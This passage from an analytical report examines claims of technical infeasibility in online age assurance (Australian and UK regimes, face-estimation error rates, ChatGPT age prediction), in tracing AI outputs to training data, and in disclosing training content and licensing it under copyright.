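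OpenAI has therefore replaced the request it called impossible with an easier one. This may be enough for someone who mainly wants ChatGPT to stop repeating a false date, and retraining might not have helped them. Meeting the easier request does not satisfy the right to correction, though, and it does not help a person who objects to the use of their data in training.

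## Telling children from adults online

Claims that watermarks and unlearning are impossible came mostly from companies, but courts and governments joined companies in saying the same of online age checks, and several of those courts and governments later changed course. Age assurance means any method of establishing a user's age or age range. Websites have long asked visitors to type in a date of birth, but anyone can lie about it, so the dispute is about methods that don't rely on users to state their own age.

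### From "not yet" to compulsory

In 1996 the US Congress made it a crime to send indecent material over the internet to anyone under 18. A website could defend itself by showing that it had asked for a credit card or an adult access code. In *Reno v. ACLU* (1997) the Supreme Court struck down the main provisions, partly because of a lower court's findings about technology. That court had found no effective way to check the age of people using email, newsgroups or chat rooms. Websites could check credit cards, but most non-commercial sites could not afford to. The government had also offered no evidence that the person typing in a card number was an adult.

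These findings described the internet of 1996. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote separately that age gates were starting to become feasible, and that the Court had to judge the law by the internet as it then existed. In 2004 the Court kept a narrower successor law on hold, mainly because filters on home computers might protect children better and burden adults less. It noted that the evidence about technology was already five years old.

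A 2017 law in the United Kingdom required commercial pornography sites to check ages. The government postponed the start more than once, the last time because it had failed to notify the European Commission of the detailed rules. In October 2019 it dropped the scheme and said it would pursue the same aim through a broader law on online harms. Critics had warned that the checks would put privacy at risk and be easy to evade, but the government never found that they were impossible. Because the scheme never started, it provides no evidence about how well the checks would have worked.

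Australia's government came closer to officially finding that age checks were not yet feasible. In August 2023 it decided not to require them for pornography, saying that the market was immature and that every available technology had problems with privacy, security, effectiveness or implementation. In May 2024 it agreed to pay for a trial. Parliament then passed a law against social media accounts for under-16s in November 2024, long before the trial reported, so new test results cannot explain the reversal.

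In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the US Supreme Court upheld a Texas age-check law by six votes to three. The law required sites with a large share of sexual material to check visitors' ages using government identification or transaction records, such as mortgage or employment records. The majority noted that pornography sites and other industries already used both methods. But the result depended mainly on the legal question of how strong a justification Texas needed for burdening adults' speech. The majority chose a less demanding test than the Court had used in 1997 and 2004, and the dissenters would have kept the stricter one. The ruling therefore shows that a state may require these checks, but it provides little evidence about how often they go wrong.

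### Three kinds of check

Age Check Certification Scheme's *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part A* (2025), the main report of the Australian trial, distinguishes verification, estimation and inference.

Age verification software finds a person's date of birth in a passport, a database or another reliable source, confirms that it belongs to the person at the screen, and tells the website whether they are old enough, without having to reveal their name or date of birth. In the trial, the best systems wrongly passed about 3% of people who were too young and wrongly refused about 3% of those who were old enough. Several providers could not check whether somebody had reported a document lost or stolen. Verification also does not work for people without documents, which is a serious problem at 16, when many people do not yet have a driving licence.

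Age estimation uses physical features, usually the face, to estimate how old someone is. The user takes a selfie, and a model trained on photographs of people of known age estimates the user's age. No documents are needed, and some products run entirely on the user's phone, so the picture never leaves it. The estimate is typically off by a few years, which matters far more for a 15-year-old than for a 40-year-old.

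Age inference draws conclusions about a person's age from other facts about them. Somebody on the Australian electoral roll is probably at least 18, because that is the voting age. Other systems use how long an email address has existed or how a person uses an app. The error depends on which fact is used. Absence from the roll is weak evidence of a person's age, and a child who uses a parent's old email address may look like an adult. The trial's headline statistics for inference include its speed (usually under five seconds) but no error rate.

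Providers often combine the three methods, starting with the least intrusive and asking for documents only if the answer is still uncertain. The trial's term for this is successive validation.

### How accurate face estimation has become

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the main independent test of age estimation. In *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation*, Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2024) tested software on about 11 million photographs from visa applications, immigration offices, border crossings and arrests. Their main measure was the mean absolute error, the average number of years by which an estimate is too high or too low. On the same set of visa photographs, the lowest error fell from 4.3 years in NIST's 2014 test to 3.1 years in the 2024 test.

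An updated edition from August 2025 shows how much the accuracy of age estimates depends on the photograph. For people aged 18 to 24, one of the better programs was off by an average of 1.9 years on arrest photographs and 3.0 years on visa photographs. A weaker one was off by 2.8 years on arrest photographs and 10.5 years on visa photographs. According to NIST's *daon_001* (2026), the visa pictures measure only 252 by 300 pixels, and some are photographs of printed photographs. Buyers therefore need a description of the test pictures as well as a vendor's error figure.

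Biometric Update's *Latest NIST age estimation test shows gains by Cognitec, Idemia, Innovatrics, Yoti* reported in 2025 that Yoti had the lowest average error for ages 13 to 16, about two years. That is impressive for an estimate from a face, but large compared with the gap between a 15-year-old and a 16-year-old.

Shops deal with the same problem by asking for identification from anyone who looks under 25, even if the legal age is 18. NIST runs an equivalent test, Challenge 25, which counts how often software takes somebody aged 14 to 17 for over 25. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* gives the results of 15 May 2026, in which the German company Dermalog had the lowest rate, 1.7%, with a margin of error of one percentage point. Face estimation can therefore keep out nearly all children if the threshold is set far enough above the legal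 age, but everyone who looks between 18 and 25 then needs a second check. This is manageable for a shop, but a social network whose users are mostly young would have to ask a large share of them for identification such as a passport.

Accuracy also varies between groups of people. Biometric Update reported that in February 2026 a program from the American company ROC had the lowest error for people from West Africa, at 2.9 years for women and 2.5 for men. The same program ranked only 25th at avoiding wrongful passes among people aged 17 to 22. Hanaoka and colleagues found that no program was best for everyone. They tested stored photographs, not live sessions, and did not measure the effect of make-up, masks or other tricks, so their results do little to show how the programs would perform on a teenager who is trying to look older.

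### The Australian trial

The Australian government's communications department paid the Age Check Certification Scheme, a British company that certifies age checks, to run the trial. The trial covered 48 providers and more than 60 technologies, including parental controls and parental consent systems. The team reviewed each provider's description of its product, interviewed vendors, ran laboratory tests, and sent "mystery shoppers" to try the systems as customers would. It also tested the systems in schools in five states and territories, where between 1,250 and 1,300 people took part. Toby Walsh, a professor of AI at the University of New South Wales, reviewed the plan and praised it, but his published statement covers the trial's design, not its results.

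The final report, dated August 2025, found that age assurance "can be done in Australia" and that no substantial technological limitations prevented it. *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part D* (Age Check Certification Scheme, 2025) gives the detailed results for face estimation. The table shows how often six systems judged people to be 16 or over.

| True age | Tests | Judged 16 or over |
|---|---|---|
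| Under 13 | 1,438 | 25% |
| 13 | 1,245 | 38% |
| 14 | 1,329 | 59% |
| 15 | 374 | 73% |
| 16 | 770 | 86% |
| 17 | 901 | 91% |
| 18 | 1,987 | 98% |

A perfect check would give 0% in the first four rows and 100% in the rest. About 43% of all tests on under-16s ended in a wrongful pass. The systems evidently tended to overestimate age, since estimates that were too high as often as too low would put more than half of 15-year-olds below 16. A provider can correct for this by requiring a higher estimated age, but it will then refuse more people who are 16 or 17.

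These figures also make the technology look somewhat better than it is. The testers left out two providers because of "consistent poor performance" at this threshold, which they said would have skewed the results unfairly. That makes sense if the aim is to show what decent systems can do, but a platform could have bought from either excluded provider. The testers also ran the fewest tests on 15-year-olds, the age at which errors matter most. The text beside the table gives wrongful refusal rates of 8.5% for 16-year-olds and 2.6% for 17-year-olds, but the table gives 13.9% and 8.7%.

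The Age Check Certification Scheme calls it a "fundamental misunderstanding" to expect age estimation to enforce an exact age without either tolerating errors or adding a buffer. For a limit of 16, it found that wrongful passes became rare once a system required an estimated age of 19 or 20. Anyone who looked younger than that but not clearly a child would have to prove their age in another way. This is a fair account of how to use the technology, but the buffer makes a rule about 16-year-olds depend on documents that many of them don't have.

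The trial also found no single solution that suited every use and none that was guaranteed to work in every deployment. Defences against injection attacks, in which someone bypasses the camera by feeding a false video straight into the software, were still developing. Verifying children's exact ages would probably need new access to school or health records. The trial found "concerning evidence" that some providers were building tools to let police, regulators or coroners retrace how a person had proved their age, and that a few kept full biometric or document data on every user without being asked to.

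"No substantial technological limitations" therefore meant that the products existed, ran on ordinary phones and could fit into a website's sign-up process. This is strong evidence against the claim that the technology is "not ready yet". The trial left policymakers to set an acceptable error rate and did not check whether any product complied with Australian law. In 2023 the government had objected that every method had problems with privacy, security, effectiveness or implementation, and the trial found examples of all four. The two official positions conflict less than they appear to, because by 2025 the government had accepted a lower standard in the new law, which requires platforms to take only "reasonable steps".

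### The critics

John Pane, chair of the digital rights group Electronic Frontiers Australia, sat on the trial's advisory board until he resigned in mid-August 2025 over the preliminary findings and press release that the project issued in June. After the final report came out, he wrote that "private, efficient and effective" was an aspiration and did not describe all the methods tested, and that the report read like a sales pitch for the industry.

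His best point is about privacy. Electronic Frontiers Australia argues that nobody can establish how a company handles data by reading its privacy policy, and calls the attempt "privacy washing". The trial did rely heavily on such documents. For age estimation, it checked whether each provider's description of its product was consistent with its privacy policy. A company could pass that check and still handle data carelessly. The main report partly concedes this, saying that the team could not examine 48 providers deeply enough to clear any of them on privacy or security.

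Pane also objected to the trial's proposal that regulators give clearer guidance to providers that kept too much data. He wrote that the privacy regulator had published such guidance for over 20 years, and that providers should simply destroy the data once they had checked a person's age. He also said that the methods were highly error-prone between the ages of about 15 and 18, which the trial's own table supports. The complaint about tone also has some merit, since the report describes the sector as "vibrant, creative and innovative" and treats Yoti's published figures about its own product as verified evidence of progress.

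He went further and called the under-16 law a Trojan horse for a national digital identity system. He argued that unreliable face estimates create demand for identity documents, which strengthens the government's case for digital ID. This prediction about incentives is plausible, but his statement contains no evidence that anyone intended this outcome.

The minister for communications had been more optimistic about the trial, saying it showed "many effective options" and that platforms could safeguard privacy, but this does not answer the objection about privacy policies. Officials did respond to a separate criticism, about bias. The main report found that the systems performed broadly consistently across ethnic groups, but the volume on estimation reports lower accuracy for non-Caucasian users and more wrongful passes for people with darker skin. When Biometric Update covered an analysis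 that disputed the main finding, a spokesperson for eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, defended the trial's testing as important and independent. The spokesperson also conceded much of the criticism, saying the tools needed continual retraining to improve on ages 13 to 15 and on the range of ethnicities in Australia.

### What an error rate does to 100,000 users

Suppose a platform has 100,000 users, of whom 10% are under 16. Its age check catches 90% of the under-16s and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else.

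The check catches 9,000 of the 10,000 children and misses the other 1,000. It also flags 4,500 of the 90,000 users who are old enough, so a third of the 13,500 people it flags should have passed.

That proportion depends on how many of the users are children. If only 2% are under 16, the same check catches 1,800 of them and wrongly flags 4,900 other people, so nearly three-quarters of those it flags are old enough. For this reason, the Age Check Certification Scheme's *Measurement of Age Assurance Technologies* calls reporting only how often a check wrongly passes people inadequate. It recommends also reporting how often the check rightly passes people, and what share of those it passes are old enough. In the first example, that share is almost 99%, even though 1,000 children get through.

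If all 13,500 flagged users showed a document, and verification made errors at the rate of the trial's best systems, this second check would clear all but about 140 of the 4,500 users who were wrongly flagged. It would also let through about 270 of the 9,000 children whom the first check had caught. These figures assume that everyone has a document and agrees to show it, which is optimistic for 16-year-olds and for adults who distrust the platform.

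### Australia since December 2025

Since 10 December 2025, the under-16 rule has required platforms including Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok, X and YouTube to take reasonable steps to prevent under-16s from having accounts. eSafety's *Platforms restrict access to 4.7 million under-16 accounts across Australia* gives an early official figure, but the number of children kept off the platforms may be lower, because one child may have several accounts, some of them long abandoned, and may open another the next day.

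Surveys of children are a better guide. eSafety's *Early days Early Insights* (2026), part of a two-year study of more than 4,000 children and families, compares answers from just before and around the start of the rule with answers from March and April 2026. The share of under-16s with an account fell by about a fifth, from 52.4% to 42.1%. Reuters' *8 in 10 Australian Teens Still on Social Media* (2026) reported significant falls on YouTube, Snapchat and TikTok. The share using social media with or without an account fell much less, from 85.9% to 81.5%, according to Xinhua's *Social media use among Australian under-16s falling since ban implemented* (2026). The rule covers accounts, so a platform is not necessarily in breach when a child watches videos without logging in.

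Many children never had a face scan, so the scans' weaknesses in the trial can only partly explain why under-16s remain online. AdNews' *Most under 16s remain online, despite social media ban* (2026) describes a commercial survey in which only 31% of children had ever undergone a face scan for age, and close to half of those had passed as over 16. On those figures, inaccurate scans let through roughly 15% of children, while more than two-thirds had never been scanned. Children's answers to a market research company are not very firm evidence, but the gap between the two figures is large.

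Platforms also used the checks badly. eSafety's *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026), a compliance update from March, describes messages that encouraged children to take an age check even though they had already told the platform they were under 16. Some platforms then let them repeat the same check until they passed. If a 15-year-old had a 73% chance of passing each time, as in the trial, and the attempts were independent, two attempts would raise the chance to 93%. The real increase is probably smaller, because each attempt uses the same face, but a limit on attempts would cost a platform almost nothing. The regulator's other complaints, in eSafety's *Five social media platforms flagged for compliance issues*, include poor ways of reporting under-age accounts and too little effort to stop children from opening new ones, and platforms could have avoided all these problems without better estimation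 technology.

Even a perfectly accurate scan would reduce evasion but not remove it. Researchers led by the University of Newcastle followed 408 people aged 12 to 17 before the rule and three months into it. According to Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026), between 15% and 19% reported using a fake account, and between 9% and 29% reported using someone else's account. An age check at sign-up cannot identify who uses the phone afterwards. About two-thirds had encountered an age check, most commonly a photograph or a question about their age, and the question relies on users to answer truthfully.

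The effect on children's lives is less clear still. In the Newcastle study, daily use was stable among 12- and 13-year-olds, fell slightly among those aged 14 and 15, and rose among those over 16. The fall could be a real effect, since it came while use by older teenagers was rising, but 408 participants are too few to say much about each age group. eSafety found that downloads of alternative apps had spiked without a matching rise in their use. Later rounds of its study are due to examine whether children sleep better or are bullied less.

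iTnews' *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online* (2026) reports that the government defended the rule by comparing it to the minimum drinking age. The comparison is reasonable up to a point, since few people think a drinking age is pointless if some teenagers drink. But a shop that let two-thirds of its young customers buy beer without showing identification would soon be in trouble. eSafety was investigating Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube, and in June the government announced plans to double the maximum fine to A$99 million.

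### Britain since July 2025

Since 25 July 2025, the UK's Online Safety Act has required sites that allow pornography to use "highly effective" age checks. It has also required some social platforms to keep children away from pornography and from material that promotes suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. Ofcom, the communications regulator, accepts several methods, including facial age estimation, photo identification and credit card checks, but does not accept self-declared age.

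People's first visible response was to evade the checks. A virtual private network (VPN) sends a person's traffic through another country, so a website that checks only British visitors may not ask for their age. Ofcom's figures show that daily use of VPN apps in Britain roughly doubled within weeks, to more than a million people, and then partly fell back. Yahoo!'s experts had found the same weakness in 2000, when French users could hide their location with anonymizer sites. Some users also got past a face scan on the chat service Discord by showing it a character from a video game. Better software can fix that failure, but even a perfect scan can't stop VPN users who are never asked to take it.

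Traffic figures cannot show how many children the checks kept out. Pornhub's owner said in October 2025 that its British traffic had fallen by 77%. That drop includes adults who refused to prove their age and people who now appear to be in another country, and some visitors will have moved to sites that ignore the law. The owner also had a commercial reason to stress its losses because it wanted governments to move the checks to phones and other devices.

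The most concrete damage has been to privacy. In October 2025 Discord disclosed that an attacker had breached a company that handled its customer support, and might have obtained images of the identity documents of about 70,000 users worldwide. Many of them had sent the documents to appeal a decision about their age. An accurate check would have flagged fewer of these people, but the harm came from keeping the images. The trial's finding about providers that store more data than they need therefore matters. A system that estimates age on the user's phone, or deletes the document as soon as it has an answer, leaves much less for an attacker to take.

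### Age prediction in chatbots

AI companies have adopted age inference on a large scale. In January 2026 OpenAI began to introduce age prediction in ChatGPT. The software estimates whether a user is under 18 from signals such as the age they gave, how long the account has existed and when they use it. Users classified as minors get a version with more limits on subjects such as self-harm and sexual role play. Adults misclassified as minors can restore full access with a selfie or an identity document through Persona, an outside company. Character.AI, which offers conversations with invented characters, adopted a stricter policy in November 2025 and barred under-18s from open-ended chat.

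Some errors do less harm under OpenAI's approach than under the Australian rule. A 30-year-old whom ChatGPT misclassifies as a teenager can still use the chatbot, while a 16-year-old whom Instagram misclassifies as 15 may lose their account. A company using OpenAI's approach can therefore treat users as minors when it is unsure of their age without locking adults out, and OpenAI says it does this. Still, for every 100 million adult users, wrongly flagging 1% would leave a million people to choose between a restricted service and sending a selfie to another company.

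OpenAI published no error rates when it introduced the system, and outsiders would have trouble measuring them. NIST can run a face estimator on millions of stored photographs, but a researcher testing a system that relies on months of account history would need either the company's cooperation or real accounts belonging to people of known age, including children.

The Australian rule does not fill the gap either. Holt (2026) reports in *Australia's social media ban for under-16s has had limited impact so far* that eSafety found no statistically significant change in children's use of AI chatbots after the rule took effect. That counts against the fear that children barred from social media would turn to chatbots instead, at least in the first three months. It also means that children who already used chatbots were still using them, and that their protection depended largely on checks whose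 accuracy only the companies knew.

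## Tracing outputs to training data and training on licensed work

Authors, publishers and musicians who object to AI training have been told that three things are infeasible: tracing which works shaped a model's output, listing what a developer trained on, and training a competitive model without unlicensed copyrighted work. These claims depend on different facts, though people often conflate them. A developer that can't explain why its model wrote a sentence may still have a complete list of the files it trained on, and that list wouldn't show whether the model could have been competitive without them.

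### Leaving one work out

Attribution means identifying which training data contributed to a model's output. The usual definition imagines training the model again without one document and measuring what changes, which researchers call the leave-one-out effect. In the notation of *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), slightly simplified, the effect of removing document z is

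f(q; θ(D without z)) − f(q; θ(D))

Here D is the training data, θ(D) is the set of parameters that training on D produces, and f measures how well the model does on a case q. For a language model, q can be a paragraph it wrote and f can be the loss, which is higher when the model assigns the paragraph a lower probability. If leaving a novel out of the training data sharply raises the loss, the novel helped to produce the paragraph.

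Ranking every document this way requires training a new model for each one. OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, learned from about 3.2 billion documents. If one training run cost a million dollars, the ranking would cost about $3.2 quadrillion. The runs would also need to be repeated, because two runs on the same data give slightly different models. *LoRIF* (2026) used 2,550 training runs to find the true effects of 50 documents on GPT2-small, a very small language model. It trained one model on all the data and 50 models with one document missing from each, and did this from 50 different random starting points.

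Cost is therefore an overwhelming objection to producing a complete ranking, but a weaker one in a single dispute. To learn what a newspaper's archive contributed, a developer could remove the whole archive at once and retrain a few times. This would still be very expensive for one of the largest models, but a smaller model trained on similar data might give a useful answer.

Leaving out one document can also give a misleading answer. Suppose that two identical articles are each enough to teach the model a fact. Removing either one changes nothing, so both score zero, although the model would not know the fact if both were removed. The Shapley value, from game theory, deals with this by averaging each article's contribution over every possible order of adding the articles. Whichever comes first gets the credit, so on average each gets half. The exact calculation needs a model for every subset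 of the data, which for only 20 articles means 1,048,576 models. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) describes the computation such methods require as infeasible even for moderately sized models.

### Estimating the effect without retraining

Influence functions estimate the leave-one-out effect from a single trained model. They come from the statistics of the 1970s, and *Under the Influence* (2026) credits Koh and Liang with adapting them to deep learning in 2017. The estimate is

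change in loss on q ≈ (1/n) × ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

where n is the number of training documents. The gradient ∇L(z) records how the loss on document z responds to a small change in each parameter, so it shows which parameters z pulled on during training and in which direction. ∇L(q) records the same for the output. H, the Hessian, measures how firmly the training data as a whole hold the parameters in place, and multiplying by its inverse gives more weight to pulls on parameters that move easily. The result is large and positive when z pulled the model towards producing q.

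A model with one parameter shows how this works. If the parameter is the average of 100 numbers, and that average is 50, removing a 149 from the set lowers the parameter by exactly 1, to 49. The formula estimates this shift with the term (1/n) × H⁻¹∇L(z). If the loss is half the squared distance from the average, H is 1 and the gradient is 50 − 149, which gives −0.99. This is close to the true shift and doesn't require calculating a new average.

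It works so well because the loss in this example is a simple bowl and the average lies exactly at the bottom. In a large neural network, the loss often has flat stretches and places where it curves downwards, and developers rarely train until the loss reaches a minimum. H is also too big to handle directly, with 49 quintillion entries for a model with 7 billion parameters. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) lists the usual workarounds, which include approximating H, compressing the gradients, and adding up each document's effect during training.

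These shortcuts make the calculation practical on more models, but their accuracy is doubtful. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* cites several studies that found influence functions fragile, numerically unstable and inaccurate on larger networks. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites recent evidence that the estimates can only weakly match the actual effect of removing or reweighting documents in a language model's training data. *Under the Influence* adds that the approach tends to miss the effects of groups of documents, which matters a great deal for a publisher with a million articles.

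Researchers have trouble measuring the accuracy of attribution scores because finding the right answer requires the retraining they are trying to avoid. One common test trains models on random subsets of the data and checks whether the scores predict how those models behave. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) uses a test that needs less compute. It trains the model a little more on the top-ranked documents and checks whether the output becomes more likely. If it does, this shows that the documents can push the model towards the output, but not that the model would have written something else without them. The paper therefore also includes a check by full retraining.

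An older benchmark, which *TRAK* (2023) used, tests whether a method can find the training passages that state a fact the model has learned. This is closer to what an author might want, but a passage can state a fact without being the one the model learned it from.

In late 2026, therefore, still nobody can reliably say which works shaped an output of a leading model. The limits are cost and accuracy, and no proof rules out a better estimate.

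### Finding the same words

A developer can much more easily find where an output's exact words appear in the training data. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a public tool that does this for the Allen Institute's models, searching all 4.6 trillion tokens of training text while the user waits.

The tool uses a prepared index that lists every position in the training text, sorted alphabetically by the words that follow, so looking up a phrase is like looking up a word in a dictionary. Each comparison halves the part of the list left to search, so about 42 comparisons are enough to search 4.6 trillion positions. When a model answers a question, the tool finds the longest stretches of the answer that occur word for word in the training data. It keeps the longest and most unusual of these, roughly one for every 20 tokens of the answer, fetches up to ten documents for each,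 and ranks the documents by how well they fit the whole conversation.

In a test on 98 conversations, with answers averaging 458 tokens, this took about 4.5 seconds per answer. It ran on one rented server with 40 terabytes of storage. When GPT-4o rated the documents for relevance from 0 to 3, the top document averaged 1.82 and the top five averaged 1.50, so many of the matches were only loosely related to the subject.

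A text match does not show that a document influenced the model's answer. Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat the matched documents as causes of the answer, or even as citations for it. In one of their examples, the model wrote a story in the style of Tolkien that included the words "I'm going on an adventure", and the tool found them in fan fiction about hobbits. The model may have learned the phrase from the fan fiction, from one of the many other places where people repeat it, or from some combination of these. Royalties based on such matches might therefore go to the fan rather than to Tolkien's estate.

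Exact matching also fails when the wording changes. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on program code with renamed variables and other identifiers. OLMoTrace beat a rival method on snippets of seven tokens, which seldom contain a renamed identifier. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, it trailed by 30 to 45 points on a 100-point scale where ranking the true source first scores highest. Each new name breaks the match, leaving short fragments that many programs share. Exact matching has the same difficulty when a model paraphrases a journalist's reporting.

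Some AI services, such as chatbots that search the web before answering, have a record of the pages they fetched and can list them. The UK Government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) therefore says that the feasibility of naming an output's sources depends on the type of service. A company's claim that attribution is impossible may be true of what its model learned in training but false of articles the model retrieved to answer a question.

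### Credit, payment and proof in court

How good attribution has to be depends on its purpose. For credit, a list of likely sources may be enough if the service presents them as likely, not certain. Readers can open a listed document and judge the connection, and a mistake does limited harm. OLMoTrace already provides such a list for quotations and distinctive phrases, but it would miss a writer whose ideas the model had paraphrased.

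Payment is more demanding if it depends on each work's influence on each output. Random errors might even out over millions of answers, but a method that consistently overstates the influence of much-copied text would keep paying the wrong people. Influence scores are currently a poor basis for dividing royalties because they agree only weakly with the results of actual retraining.

But a developer can pay for using a work in training regardless of what the model later outputs, as a publisher's licence might require. The UK Government's report describes a proposal under consideration in India that would let developers train on copyright works and make them pay royalties once they sell the resulting system. Someone would have to set the rate and divide the money. This would not depend on tracing outputs to their sources, but according to the report, it is likely to be difficult to find a rate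 that all sides consider fair.

Courts often need proof of copying instead. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *AI, copyright and the creative industries* (2026) gives the British test for infringement as whether somebody has copied all or a substantial part of a protected work without permission or an exception. If copying a book into a training set counts, the claimant has to prove that the book was in the set. A file list or a search of the dataset can prove this, and an influence score adds little.

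If the complaint is about the output, a long passage that matches the book is strong evidence by itself. The committee cites research from 2026 that extracted nearly word-for-word copies of entire books from some commercial models. It also cites a German ruling, under appeal when the committee reported in March 2026, that both a model's memorised copy of a work and the text it outputs can infringe copyright. Rights holders who try such extraction told the committee that it "takes time and does not always work". A failed attempt proves little, because a model trained on a book may be unable to reproduce it.

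When a case does depend on causation, retraining the model without the claimant's works would provide better evidence than an influence score, which the other side's expert could attack on all the grounds above. Even perfect attribution might not help an artist whose style a model imitates. The committee notes that copyright protects particular expressions but not style, so proof that a model learned from someone's paintings would not make every imitation an infringement.

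### Listing what went in

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content they used for training. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) gives providers a form to fill in, which the Commission calls a "common minimal baseline".

On the form, providers must list the types of data, such as text, images and video, with the size of each and the dates they acquired the data. They must name the main public datasets they used and identify their web crawlers (programs that collect pages automatically), with each crawler's purpose and the kind of content it gathered. They must also say whether they trained on users' data or on AI-generated data, and how they respected requests not to use a work. They do not have to list individual works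 or reveal trade secrets. California has required a "high-level summary" of datasets since January 2026, including who owns them and whether they contain copyrighted material.

These laws make it hard to argue that developers cannot disclose anything useful, but a summary by source may not tell a novelist whether a developer trained on her book. If a company names a large web collection, she still has to find out whether it included her book and whether the company filtered the book out before training. The Creative Rights in AI Coalition told the Lords committee that the EU's summaries lacked the detail rights holders needed to work out whether and how a developer had used their works.

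The dispute is therefore mostly about listing works one by one. In the UK Government's consultation, developers gave several reasons why this would be difficult and costly. A single web page may contain an article, a photograph and a song lyric, each with a different owner. No complete register of copyright works exists, and the information attached to files is often missing or wrong. Developers also collect many works that they never use. The Startup Coalition, which represents young British technology companies, said that software could not list works accurately without people to check it, and that small firms could not afford those checks.

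Many rights holders replied that a company must already know what it trained on, so disclosure would only require keeping a record. Both sides have a point, because they are describing different lists. A developer can list files and web addresses from its own systems, but listing the works and their owners requires facts it may never have had.

Two open projects show how much of the first kind of list a developer can compile. OLMoTrace can search every document its models were trained on, and it gives the original page's address for most web documents. The Common Pile, a collection of openly licensed text discussed below, includes a document count for each of its 30 sources. Its creators also found that ownership records can be unreliable, because people often repost copyrighted work under a licence they had no right to give. The team left out several well-known sources for this reason.

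A proposal in the British consultation would avoid much of the difficulty. Developers would publish their sources in general terms and give details about individual works when a rights holder asked. OLMoTrace suggests how this could work for text. A novelist could submit a few paragraphs of her work, and the developer could search its index for them without having to identify the owner of anything else.

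The index need not be expensive by industry standards. If storage grew in proportion to the text, a developer with 36 trillion tokens would need roughly 300 terabytes, compared with OLMoTrace's 40. Pictures and music would need other search methods, and a company that had deleted its training records could not offer the service for old models. Commercial developers might also object that repeated searches would reveal trade secrets, which is a reason to limit access but does not make the search infeasible.

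### The British argument over disclosure

Parliament considered the question in 2025 during its work on the Data (Use and Access) Bill. Baroness Kidron, a film-maker who sits in the House of Lords, proposed a series of amendments to make developers more open about their training data. The government opposed them, but ministers did not say that disclosure was technically impossible.

Chris Bryant, a minister, told the Commons on 7 May that "Surely it cannot be impossible for us to find a technical solution", according to Hansard's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [Lords]* (2025). He meant a simple system through which creators could assert their rights on every platform, not a list of training data. He reasoned that people who can develop AI should be able to build such a system. This is encouraging but a weak argument, since skill at building one thing doesn't guarantee that another can be built.

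Baroness Jones, who spoke for the government in the Lords, was more cautious. Hansard's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]* (2025) records her saying on 19 May that Kidron's earlier amendments would have committed the government to "prematurely implementing transparency obligations" without considering how they would work in practice. She wanted to settle who would enforce the duties, and to deal with licensing, payment and technical standards at the same time. She objected that the policy was not ready, which is a claim about the government's own preparation. She promised technical working groups as soon as the bill passed, and legislation based on "evidence and workability". Viscount Camrose, for the opposition, urged her to move faster and warned that the perfect was the enemy of the good.

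The Commons did not give feasibility as its formal reason either. UK Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]* shows that the Commons rejected one of the amendments because it "would involve charges on public funds", a standard wording for amendments that would cost the government money. Another amendment would have required a ministerial statement and a draft bill on copyright and transparency. Hansard records that the Commons rejected it because the statement was "unnecessary", a reason the Lords considered on 4 June.

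The two houses reached agreement on 11 June. Five days later, Baroness Jones sought to clarify her remark about legislating on transparency later, acknowledging that it might have suggested the government already had a specific statutory power to do so (*Letter from Baroness Jones to Lord Forsyth*, 2025). The final Act required the government to publish a report on copyright and AI.

The working groups met in November and December, about five months after the bill passed. One of them discussed training data. Its members generally accepted that disclosure should give rights holders information they could act on, but disagreed about how detailed it had to be. Some wanted developers to keep full records that rights holders could consult, while others thought this would be too great a burden for small companies.

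The Lords committee published its conclusions on 6 March 2026. It called transparency the "key battleground" in building a market for licences. According to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and copyright* (2026), it recommended a transparency duty more detailed than the EU's. The culture secretary, Lisa Nandy, had told the committee that government had a strong role in setting such requirements because industry could not do it alone.

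The government's report followed on 18 March. More than 90% of respondents to the consultation's question on disclosure thought developers should reveal their sources, though many responses to the consultation came from the creative industries and followed template letters. The government agreed that more openness would help rights holders, and dropped its earlier preference for a broad copyright exception from which they could opt out. But it did not propose a duty to disclose. It said it would work with industry on good practice, monitor developments abroad, and avoid disproportionate effects on AI development.

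The report sets out the developers' objections without deciding whether they are right. It quotes people who thought disclosure would cost little and people who feared it would cost a lot, but gives no figures from either group. An official trial could have measured how long a few developers took to answer requests about known works and what errors they made. That would have tested "workability" more directly than gathering more opinions.

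### OpenAI's claim about copyrighted material

The best-known claim about training without unlicensed work comes from OpenAI (2024), which told the Lords committee in written evidence dated December 2023 that it would be "impossible to train today's leading AI models without using copyrighted materials". The company said that copyright covers almost every kind of human expression, including blog posts, photographs, forum posts and scraps of code. It also listed government documents, although text by US federal employees is in the public domain.

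OpenAI's statement is hard to dispute if taken literally, but it is weaker than the claim people usually discuss, because "copyrighted" work includes licensed work. A scientific article under a Creative Commons licence is still copyrighted, though its author has already given permission to reuse it. In the same evidence, OpenAI said that it licensed some of its training data and mentioned a deal with the Associated Press. A developer could therefore accept OpenAI's statement and still train only on work it had permission to use.

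OpenAI went on to say that training only on out-of-copyright books and drawings from over a hundred years ago might make an interesting experiment, but that the resulting systems would not serve people's present needs. This made the alternative look worse than it was, because it left out the large amount of modern work available under open licences.

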